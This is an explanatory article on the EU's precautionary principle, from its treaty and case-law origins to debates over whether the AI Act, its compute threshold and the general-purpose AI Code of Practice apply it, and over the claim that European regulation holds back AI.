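# The precautionary principle, the EU AI Act, and the charge that Europe over-regulates

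## What the precautionary principle means in EU law

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The treaties of the European Union make it a basis of environmental policy. Critics in the United States, in industry and in Europe argue that the same thinking shaped the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and that it holds back innovation in Europe. Defenders of the Act reject the charge. People use the name for rules of very different strength, so this section begins with the EU's own version and its texts, tests and court cases.

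### From Vorsorge to Article 191

The precautionary principle started in national law. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, trace it to the German environmental policy of Vorsorge (both prudence and foresight) and to Swedish antipollution rules that by 1981 let officials act before they were sure of the facts. Germany then took its approach to the international conferences on the North Sea, where governments disagreed about whether to wait for proof of damage. In 1987 ministers there accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had clearly established a causal link. In 1990 they promised action on persistent, toxic substances even without scientific evidence of such a link.

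The most widely known wording is milder. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, lack of full certainty about a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The principle does not require a ban, or require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

In the same year, governments wrote the principle into EU law through the Maastricht Treaty. It is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties. Under the consolidated text (European Union, 2012), environmental policy must aim at "a high level of protection" and "shall be based on the precautionary principle". It must also be based on the principles of preventing damage, correcting it at its source and making the polluter pay.

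The treaty mentions the precautionary principle only for environmental policy, and it neither defines the principle nor sets a test for using it. But the next paragraph of the same article, Article 191(3), requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action".

### How the principle reached health and food

Judges also developed much of the principle's meaning. In 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld an export ban on British beef during the "mad cow" crisis. It held that when risks to human health are uncertain, the EU institutions may take protective measures before it is fully clear whether those risks are real and how serious they are. In support, the court cited the treaty's section on the environment, which lists protecting human health among its aims.

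Four years later, the court below it, the Court of First Instance, made the broadest statement of the principle in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). Drug companies had challenged orders from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take their appetite suppressants off the market. The judges reasoned that the treaty demands a high level of protection for health and consumers too, and that it requires the institutions to build health and environmental protection into all their policies. They concluded that the precautionary principle had to apply in all those fields. They called it "a general principle of Community law" (the older name for most EU law) and defined it as requiring authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones.

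Legislators did the same for food in Article 7 of the General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, which allows provisional measures where an assessment of the available information finds a possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty persists. *The precautionary principle*, an official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lists consumer policy and animal and plant health as areas where the principle applies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar spread in international law, from the environment to public health and then to potentially dangerous technologies in general.

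### The Commission's steps

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the fullest account of how officials should use the principle. It is guidance and does not change the law. The Council, made up of national ministers, had asked for clear guidelines, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism.

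Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon. They must then obtain a scientific evaluation, as complete as the data allow. In its full form this means finding what could do the harm, how severe the harm is and at what dose, how much of the population or environment is exposed, and what overall risk results. Finally, the evaluation must leave the risk uncertain, because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. (If the science settles the matter, officials can regulate on the science and have no need of precaution.)

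Officials can act on incomplete evidence, but only after someone has done the evaluation. They should not treat the lack of causal proof or of a probability estimate as grounds for inaction, and they should take due account of a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

Whether to act at all is then a political question about how much risk a society will accept. The European Commission is explicit that doing nothing can be a proper answer, as can paying for research or warning the public. If the authorities do adopt a measure, it has to pass the tests that apply to any management of risk:

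- It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. Officials should look at less restrictive alternatives and must not aim at zero risk, though a total ban is sometimes the only response available.
- It must not discriminate, so comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- It must be consistent with measures in similar fields, including fields where the science is complete.
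- Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in the short and the long run. They should include an economic analysis where one is feasible, but the protection of health weighs more than economic considerations.
- It must stay open to review. The measure lasts while the science remains inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, and new findings may require officials to change or abolish it.

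EU law requires firms to get approval before they sell drugs, pesticides or food additives. This is an ex ante rule, which a firm must meet before it sells or uses a product, as opposed to liability after harm. The law treats these substances as hazardous until the firm's own research shows otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but the Commission wants to decide this case by case rather than setting a general rule.

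### Virginiamycin: the Pfizer case

For many years farmers mixed small doses of antibiotics into feed so that animals would reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, made only by Pfizer Animal Health. Bacteria in livestock might become resistant to the drug, and the resistance might pass to people. Doctors might then lose virginiamycin and the other streptogramins as treatments for dangerous infections.

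In *The Precautionary Principle*, Segnana (2002) describes a much messier scientific evaluation. Denmark banned the additive based on a report by its veterinary laboratory, which conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins and that there was no acute threat. The Commission consulted its scientific committee on animal nutrition, which in July 1998 found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and added that a full risk assessment would have to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passes from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

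The experts had advised that the data did not justify a ban, but in December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics also used in human medicine. It left four more on the market and described the ban as an interim measure that could be reconsidered in light of later research.

Pfizer sued (Case T-13/99), arguing that the institutions had pursued "zero risk" and put political expediency ahead of science. It lost in September 2002. Bo Vesterdorf, the president of the Court of First Instance, writes in the court's annual report, *Proceedings of the Court of First Instance in 2002*, that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture" but does not require conclusive proof. The risk must appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the institutions act. The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary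 principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), ties this standard to the meaning of risk, which entails some probability that the harm will occur. A purely hypothetical risk does not meet the standard. If it did, officials could ban anything, since no producer can show that the chance of harm is zero.

The court accepted fairly modest evidence as sufficient. The institutions had three scientific studies on the link between the additive and resistance in humans, none definitive, and recommendations from the World Health Organization and other bodies to phase the practice out. The judges also gave weight to the seriousness of the harm. Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were coming, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered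 that resistance is virtually irreversible, that medicine needs several antibiotics in reserve, and that protecting the most vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim.

The judges held that scientists assess the risk and institutions with political responsibility decide whether it is acceptable. The institutions may depart from an expert opinion, but their reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The court was more lenient about the rat study, which the committee had dismissed without a reasoned opinion. It accepted, as an exception, that the institutions already knew enough to judge the study themselves.

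The court then found the ban proportionate to the aim of protecting human health. In the parallel *Alpharma* case, it also accepted the Council's criterion of excluding antibiotics that doctors also use, even though nobody had asked the committee about the drug at issue. In both cases the judges looked only for manifest errors. *Pfizer* therefore shows how far the institutions may go, but it did not require them to ban the drug.

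The Commission lost in *Artegodan*, decided two months later. The court held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of the obesity drugs at issue, and that the withdrawals would have been invalid even if it had. An authority that withdraws an approved medicine need not resolve the scientific uncertainty, but it must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about the drug's safety or efficacy. The Commission relied on the same data it had accepted in 1996. Medical opinion about how to judge obesity drugs had changed, but the court held that this could not justify a withdrawal without new data.

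### Weak and strong forms

Rio's Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak form, in which uncertainty about a harm does not rule out acting to prevent it. The strong form requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe before going ahead. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defends a version of the strong form, but only for extreme cases, where the damage could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction.

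Most EU law is closer to the Rio Declaration's version of the principle. The institutions may act under uncertainty, but only after an evaluation, and they must justify and revisit their measures. Two features of EU law are stronger. Firms must establish that medicines, pesticides and additives are safe before they can be approved, and the definition in *Artegodan* requires authorities to take appropriate measures rather than merely permitting them to. Leonelli (2020), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, accordingly treats the principle as a limit on the institutions' discretion that opponents of lax rules can invoke against them. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), the subject of *Fact or fiction*, the Court of Justice considered whether the EU's pesticides regulation was precautionary enough and upheld it.

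The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts the weak form, made the best-known objection to the strong form in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that regulation and inaction both carry risks. A rule against any step not proven safe would forbid a new drug, but it would also forbid withholding the drug from patients who may die without it. Taken literally, the rule forbids every option, so nobody can follow it. In practice, people get around this by considering some risks and overlooking others.

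As a matter of logic, Sunstein's objection does not have much force against the EU version of the principle, since both Article 191(3) and the Commission's guidance require officials to count the costs of acting as well as of not acting. The judges in *Artegodan* considered some of these costs themselves, writing that where there is no solid evidence against a medicine, the need to keep a range of treatments available is a reason to leave it on the market. Sunstein's objection has more force against prior approval, where a regulator who blocks a good product harms people who will never know it. It also has some force against the rule that health outranks economic interests. That rule gives no guidance when there are health risks on both sides, and it can make a large economic loss look smaller than it is.

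*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that precaution can sometimes pass a cost-benefit test, though critics commonly fault it for failing one. The costs of early intervention often add up one by one, whereas harm in a complex system can grow much faster, as it can in a pandemic.

### The innovation principle and the two kinds of error

Industry has promoted a rival to the precautionary principle, called the innovation principle, and the Commission has used it too. The innovation principle has no article in the treaties. Under its modest version, lawmakers should weigh a rule's effect on innovation before they adopt it. Under its strong version, they should promote development with as little regulation as possible, a position that *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) places at the opposite end of the debate from strict precaution.

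The strong forms of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle conflict, but Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the weak forms do not. A regulator can wrongly block a product that would have done good (a type-I error) or wrongly allow one that does harm (a type-II error). Regulators following the weak precautionary principle take the second error into account, and those following the weak innovation principle take the first into account. A sensible regulator does both. Kaivanto models this choice using signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding on noisy evidence. When the expected loss from wrongly blocking a product is small relative to that from wrongly allowing it, the best policy is to block it (a red light). When the relative loss is large, the best policy is to allow it (green), and in between it is to wait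 and monitor (amber).

An invented example shows a simpler version of Kaivanto's arithmetic. Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and blocking it would forfeit €100 million of benefits if it is harmless. The expected cost of wrongly blocking it is 95 percent of €100 million, or €95 million. Suppose also that the light is red when the ratio of the two expected costs is below 0.5 and green when it is above 2, cut-offs that are also invented.

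| Damage if the product is harmful | Expected cost of wrongly blocking | Expected cost of wrongly allowing | Ratio | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €95 million | €500 million | 0.19 | Red |
| €2 billion | €95 million | €100 million | 0.95 | Amber |
| €400 million | €95 million | €20 million | 4.75 | Green |

In the amber case, the regulator could permit a sandbox, a supervised trial of limited size and length. If the trial lowered the chance of harm to 1 percent, the ratio would rise to 4.95 and the light would turn green. If the trial raised it to 20 percent, the ratio would fall to 0.2 and the light would turn red.

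EU law puts health ahead of economic interests, and this can change the result in the example. If the damage is to health and a legislator therefore counts it double, the amber case has a ratio of about 0.48 and turns red, even though the evidence is the same.

The 5 percent is the harder problem, because the precautionary principle applies when science cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Two regulators who accept the same formula may therefore use very different numbers. A sandbox helps if the harm appears quickly, but much less if it appears ten or twenty years after exposure. The European Commission observed in 2000 that authorities often need the principle for slow harms of this sort.

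## Whether the AI Act applies the precautionary principle

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on some others and leaves most alone. How precautionary it looks therefore depends on which part one reads, and people who disagree about this often have different articles in mind.

### What the Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two legal bases in the TFEU. The main one is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. Some governments had begun to explore their own AI rules, and the EU wanted a single set. Article 16, on personal data, supports only a few rules on police use of AI, such as those on remote facial recognition. Article 191, on the environment, is not a legal basis of the Act.

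The Act follows a risk-based approach, setting the weight of legal duties by the estimated risk of each use or product:

| What the Act covers | Examples | What it requires | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, inferring workers' emotions, scraping faces indiscriminately to build databases | A ban, in some cases with narrow exceptions | Article 5 |
| High-risk systems | AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or performs a safety function in a medical device | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale | Articles 6 to 15 and 43, Annex III |
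| Systems that could mislead people | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Article 50 |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | Article 53 |
| General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Models above the compute threshold | In addition, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Articles 51 and 55 |
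| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost nothing beyond existing law | Article 95 |

The Commission expects most AI systems to fall in the last row, where the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. One general duty still applies to these systems. Article 4 originally required every provider (the company that puts a system on the market) and every deployer (the organisation that uses it) to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding.

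Gasiola, Cen and Zufall explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that a provider can also take a system with a use listed in Annex III out of the high-risk category by judging, under Article 6(3), that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that judgment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

The compute threshold works differently, because it applies to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that rule, a model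 with 100 billion parameters needs 9 × 10^24 operations if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is over it. The company can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other criteria, such as its number of users, indicate a similar impact.

### The case that the Act is precautionary

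The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a historical version of this case. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024) traces the principle from the Maastricht Treaty to Article 191, then to the EU's product safety and environmental laws, and then to the AI Act. The paper argues that the EU took its usual approach to risk, which suited older "big data" systems, and applied it to generative models, where it does not fit. AEI would prefer rules for specific applications.

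The Act is less closely tied to Article 191 than AEI suggests, given the Act's legal bases. But an internal-market law can be precautionary. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has the same internal-market basis, and under its Article 1(3) the precautionary principle underpins its provisions. Judges can also apply the principle where legislators have not mentioned it, since *Artegodan* made it a general principle covering public health, safety and the environment. A court could plausibly use it to interpret the Act's rules on AI in medical devices, for example. It is much less clear that a court could do so for discrimination or privacy, which the *Artegodan* definition does not cover.

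The Act's content supports the precautionary reading better than its origins do. Article 5 bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and regulators do not have to show that a particular system has hurt anyone. High-risk systems must pass a conformity check before sale, so the provider must show compliance even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. The compute threshold uses the size of a training run, which a company can measure, as a proxy for dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

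The Act's bans are weaker evidence that it applies the precautionary principle than they first appear. Legislators would object to social scoring, for example, even if it worked exactly as intended, so their objection does not depend on uncertainty about its effects. The ban on inferring emotions at work is closer to precaution, because the Act's recitals (the numbered explanations before its articles) mention doubts about the science behind such systems. Other bans require some showing of harm. Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

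Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, sees precaution in how the EU can update the Act. A scientific panel and an advisory forum inform the Commission about new risks, and the EU can then extend the list of bans before anyone's rights are violated. The first extension, however, responded to a known harm. The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. "Nudification" apps were already in wide use, and the legislators cited their spread as a reason to act. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

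The conformity check is also less demanding than AEI's word for it, "approval", implies. Under the AI Act, Gulotta explains, companies verify their own conformity and national authorities check afterwards, though outside bodies are involved for some products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices. AEI also counted on an AI Liability Directive to make companies pay for unexpected harm, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. The high-risk rules are ex ante, but they are much closer to EU law on machinery than to EU law on medicines.

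### The case that it is not

Vargas and De Gregorio find that the EU has not formally invoked the precautionary principle in its digital policies of the last decade, including its data protection law (the GDPR) and its law on online platforms (the Digital Services Act). The AI Act's recitals on its aims and legal bases do not mention precaution either. They refer to health, safety, fundamental rights, the free movement of AI products and support for innovation.

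Vargas and De Gregorio see three differences between digital laws such as the AI Act and older risk regulation. First, digital law leaves much of the risk assessment to companies, partly because only they have the data and know how their systems work. Food and drug companies supply data, but public bodies such as the European Medicines Agency make the decision. Second, digital law judges risk against fundamental rights. Officials can measure a pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, but lost privacy and damage to democracy have no comparable unit. Third, digital law usually leads to a correction, such as closer monitoring for bias, where precautionary law might impose a ban or a fixed limit. Vargas and De Gregorio do see elements of precaution in two parts of the AI Act, the prohibited practices and the compute threshold.

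Their strongest point is about who decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission's 2000 guidance leaves that decision to political institutions, but under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system identifies the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues add that the EU has published no method for calculating risk under the Act. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick the measurements that keep their systems out of the stricter category.

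The contrast between science and rights is less convincing. Whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men is an empirical question that an auditor with the right data can answer. The law then has to set how large a gap is tolerable, but it makes the same kind of choice about pesticide residues. Both fields involve uncertainty about facts and disagreement about values, although values probably matter more in the AI Act.

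Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) found in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* that the Commission relied on public consultations for evidence when it prepared its 2021 proposal, then disregarded that evidence on several important points, including whether to write one law for all sectors or separate laws for each. In their view, consistency with EU values and existing EU law shaped the proposal more than facts about AI did. The Commission had acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the national governments later added more bans and high-risk uses and gave little explanation for their choices.

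The precautionary principle normally applies when evidence is scarce, so this finding does not by itself put the Act outside it. In *Pfizer*, the institutions explained why they acted on inconclusive studies. The problem is that nobody published a comparable explanation for the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

Some legal scholars argue that important provisions of the Act are not risk-based. The Act classifies systems mainly by fixed lists, so a simple tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. The Act excludes military AI, which could be far more dangerous. The scholars also object that the Act has no separate test for weighing benefits against risks, whereas the EU's medical devices regulation accepts a risk if the benefits outweigh it.

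Gasiola and colleagues read the Act more generously. They see its exceptions, such as the one that allows emotion recognition for medical reasons, as balancing harms against purposes. This is a fair account of how legislators drew the categories, but it helps less with an individual product, since it remains unclear whether the maker of an opaque but very accurate diagnostic system can defend its opacity by pointing to its accuracy. Where the Act puts a harmless tool on the list and leaves the company to argue that it doesn't belong there, it resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, but without the scientific evaluation that EU law normally requires first.

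### The principle in the Code of Practice

The principle does appear by name in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a recital headed "Precautionary Principle". Companies that sign "recognise the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks where the data are too sparse or too poor for a complete assessment.

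The recital's one practical conclusion is that companies identifying systemic risks should extrapolate from how fast people are adopting their models and where research is heading. They therefore have to consider dangers that their current models do not pose. A later commitment makes this more concrete. Each signatory defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and it records the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate.

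Another recital is arguably more precautionary, though it does not use the word. Under it, companies should in many cases adopt at least state-of-the-art safety measures, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. That puts the burden of proof on the company. Samwald and colleagues balance this with a recital on proportionality and another in favour of precise safeguards, such as those that reduce the risk of biological weapons without unduly limiting useful biomedical work.

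The Code is voluntary, so a recital in it cannot turn the AI Act into a precautionary law. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. But the recital does mean that Vargas and De Gregorio's finding, which holds for the legislation, is too broad for EU digital policy as a whole. It also means that the experts who worked out the duties on the most powerful models thought precaution belonged there. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Code's chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting.

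### The compute threshold under the Commission's tests

The threshold is the part of the Act most like a precautionary measure, so it is a good candidate for the tests in the Commission's 2000 guidance.

Officials applying the precautionary principle must first identify a potentially harmful effect, and the AI Act does this. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk broadly, as a large-scale effect on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition would be too vague on its own, but the recitals name more specific dangers, including help with making weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

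The threshold fails the next test, scientific evaluation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, so its impact assessment did not evaluate their dangers. Negotiators added the threshold later. It was reasonable to use compute as a rough guide, since models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. But no study linked 10^25 operations to a particular level of danger. The same amount of compute can also produce quite different models, depending on their design and the quality of their training, and some smaller models outperform larger ones.

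The failure matters less than it would for a ban, because a model that crosses the threshold stays legal and the main consequence is that its provider must evaluate it. The threshold reverses the guidance's order by putting the legal measure before the evaluation, but the evaluation still happens. The guidance also allows paying for research, and requiring a company to do the research is a similar but stricter measure.

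The remaining condition for invoking the principle, that the risk is still uncertain, is easy to meet. Experts disagree about how likely the most serious harms are, and the Code's recital on precaution is based on the lack of adequate data.

The compute threshold is probably proportionate. An obvious alternative is to test every general-purpose model for dangerous abilities and regulate only those that have them. That would track the risk more closely, but it would impose costly testing on many small developers. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, so the threshold is a cheap way to decide who has to test. Companies can also rebut the presumption, which makes the rule less strict. They bear the burden of proof, but the guidance permits that in individual cases.

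It is unclear whether the threshold discriminates. Two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of it because one developer trained more efficiently. The Commission could correct this by consistently using its power to designate models below the threshold. Critics also say that France and Germany lobbied over the figure to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The rule applies to companies of every nationality, so the lobbying would not make it discriminatory on its face. But setting the threshold to suit two local firms would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of preventing protectionism.

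The compute threshold passes the test of consistency with similar measures, with one reservation, and does better on it than critics tend to allow. EU law often uses a quantity to decide who faces stricter duties. Under REACH, companies must provide more safety data as they make or import more tonnes of a chemical, and the Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those figures are also proxies, mainly for how many people a product might reach. The reservation is that inferring what a model can do from the compute used to train it is more speculative.

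The other clear failure is the comparison of costs and benefits. The 2021 impact assessment came before the threshold, so it could not compare 10^25 with a higher or lower figure, or with having no special duties. The negotiators did not produce a comparable study of their own. The guidance asks for an economic analysis only where one is feasible, and a defender could argue that some of the harms are so uncertain that any estimate would be mostly guesswork. But officials could at least have estimated what evaluations and incident reports would cost companies.

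The threshold easily passes the review test. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure, or add other benchmarks and indicators, without a new law as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. This flexibility partly makes up for the weak evidence behind the original figure, provided that the Commission uses what companies learn from their evaluations when it revises the threshold.

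## The case that European precaution holds back AI

*The Draghi report* (2024) is probably the most influential criticism of EU technology law. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote it after the president of the European Commission asked him for a report on European competitiveness. He chose the compute threshold as his example of precautionary law. American officials and technology companies make similar complaints, but they often object to different laws, and some want different remedies.

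### The Draghi report

Draghi argues in the first volume, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, that the EU's stance towards tech companies hampers innovation. He counts around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He says many EU laws take a precautionary approach, "dictating specific business practices ex ante to avert potential risks ex post". His example is the AI Act's compute threshold, which some leading models had already exceeded.

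The passage belongs to a list of five regulatory barriers that keep young tech companies from growing:

- Complex and costly national procedures discourage inventors from filing for intellectual property rights.
- The EU has many tech laws and regulators, and many of its laws are precautionary.
- Companies that open subsidiaries in other member states meet different requirements, more agencies and "gold plating", the extra demands that national authorities add to EU law.
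- Limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it hard to build large datasets for training AI.
- Differing national rules on public procurement raise costs for cloud providers.

Only one of the five barriers involves precaution, although the limits on data arguably do too. The other barriers exist mostly because Europe has 27 national systems, which a company would still have to deal with even if every country's rules were lenient.

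Draghi's main economic argument is that only larger companies, which often come from outside the EU, have the money and incentive to comply, and that some young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all. He cites estimates that the GDPR costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 and large organisations up to €10 million. If a firm with yearly sales of €5 million paid the first amount and a firm with sales of €10 billion paid the second, compliance would take 10% of the small firm's revenue and 0.1% of the large firm's. A strict rule aimed at American companies can therefore end up protecting them from European rivals.

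The argument that regulation weighs more heavily on small firms fits the AI Act's high-risk rules much better than its compute threshold. A ten-person start-up that sells software for screening job applicants has to meet the same requirements as a large competitor, although the Act gives small firms some relief on paperwork and fines. Few small developers can afford a training run large enough to reach the compute threshold, and most of the companies above it are American.

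Delay may also do more harm in AI than in most industries. Draghi thinks that the winners in global AI competition already take most of the market. If he is right, a European company that spends an extra year on compliance may lose its customers for good. If its founders then give up or move, the effect is the same as if a regulator had wrongly blocked the product.

Draghi calls the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR "commendable" but objects to their complexity and overlap. He does not ask for either law to be repealed. The GDPR lets member states set their own privacy rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities, so a company can get different answers to the same question about its training data. He sees an unavoidable trade-off between stronger safeguards imposed in advance and lighter rules that would encourage investment. His remedies are simpler rules, particularly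 for small firms, uniform enforcement of the GDPR, regulatory sandboxes that work the same way in every country, and a fast review of the main AI laws every three years or so. Several of these would require more action by the EU, since it would have to overrule national authorities.

In the Draghi report's most quoted AI figure, American companies receive 61 percent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. The AI Act had entered into force only a month before Draghi published the report, and none of its duties yet applied. At most, the Act may have reduced the EU's share because investors expected those duties and held back.

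Draghi himself gives more weight to other causes. The EU raises only 5 percent of the world's venture capital, while the United States raises 52 percent. Draghi thinks this is partly because start-ups in a fragmented single market have weaker growth prospects and so ask for less money, though many people blame Europe's small capital markets. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

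Research spending is another cause. European governments spend about as much on research as the American government does as a share of GDP, but only a tenth of it goes through the EU, and Draghi finds the rest poorly coordinated. The EU's main fund for radical new technologies had €256 million for 2024, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, had $4.1 billion. Europe is further behind in private research. Among the leading software and internet companies, EU firms account for 7 percent of research spending and American firms for 71 percent.

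Draghi's evidence on the total burden of regulation is mixed. In a 2023 European Investment Bank survey, 61 percent of EU companies named regulation as an obstacle to long-term investment, which is hard to dismiss. He also compares about 13,000 EU acts from 2019 to 2024 with about 3,500 US federal laws and 2,000 resolutions, but this evidence is much weaker. Only 515 of the EU acts went through the ordinary legislative procedure, most of the others are detailed implementing measures and the like, and the US figure leaves out the rules that federal agencies write. Draghi concedes that the two systems are too different for a direct comparison.

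### American officials

In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the speech as strong opposition to the EU's approach to AI. But the European laws Vance criticised by name were the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and their content, and the GDPR. *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, published by the privacy profession's trade association, the IAPP, reports that he complained of censorship under the Digital Services Act and of "endless legal compliance costs" for smaller firms under the GDPR. He also warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American tech companies.

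Vance's supporters made the link to the precautionary principle. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praises his speech as a rejection of regulation based on the principle. Vance himself argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology. Draghi makes much the same point about incumbents. But the largest incumbents are American, so if heavy AI rules protect them, the United States has less reason to object on their behalf. The administration's complaint makes more sense for laws that single out the largest platforms.

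The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) criticizes European regulation more broadly and angrily. It urges Europe to abandon its "failed focus on regulatory suffocation" and partly blames regulation for the fall in continental Europe's share of the world economy from 25 percent in 1990 to 14 percent. The chapter on Europe does not mention the AI Act. This decline is also weak evidence about regulation of any kind, because China's growth since 1990 would have reduced Europe's share even under ideal European rules.

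The same chapter lists opening European markets to American goods and services among the administration's priorities. *Why Trump's National Security Strategy is a geoeconomic trap for Europe*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, therefore says Europeans should look at the business interests behind American policy as well as the ideology. It presents the strategy's solutions as self-serving.

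Those interests were plain in the trade disputes of 2026, which were about other laws:

- **Taxes.** In June President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxes the digital services of American tech firms. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, notes that the threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States.
- **Competition and platform rules.** In July American lawmakers asked for an investigation of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. They wanted to use Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices.
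- **Fines.** Later that month the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act over its search rankings and its restrictions on steering customers to other offers. Trump threatened new tariffs in reply, according to Campbell (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*. In CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), he accuses the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

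A tariff threat over a Google fine is not evidence that the AI Act holds back European start-ups, although a government with a commercial motive can still be right about the economics. Some of those start-ups might gain from the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the companies they compete with.

In November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, reports that he then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would cover any strict AI law, including the EU's, while the second sounds more like a refusal of international governance,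 which Trump had rejected many times before.

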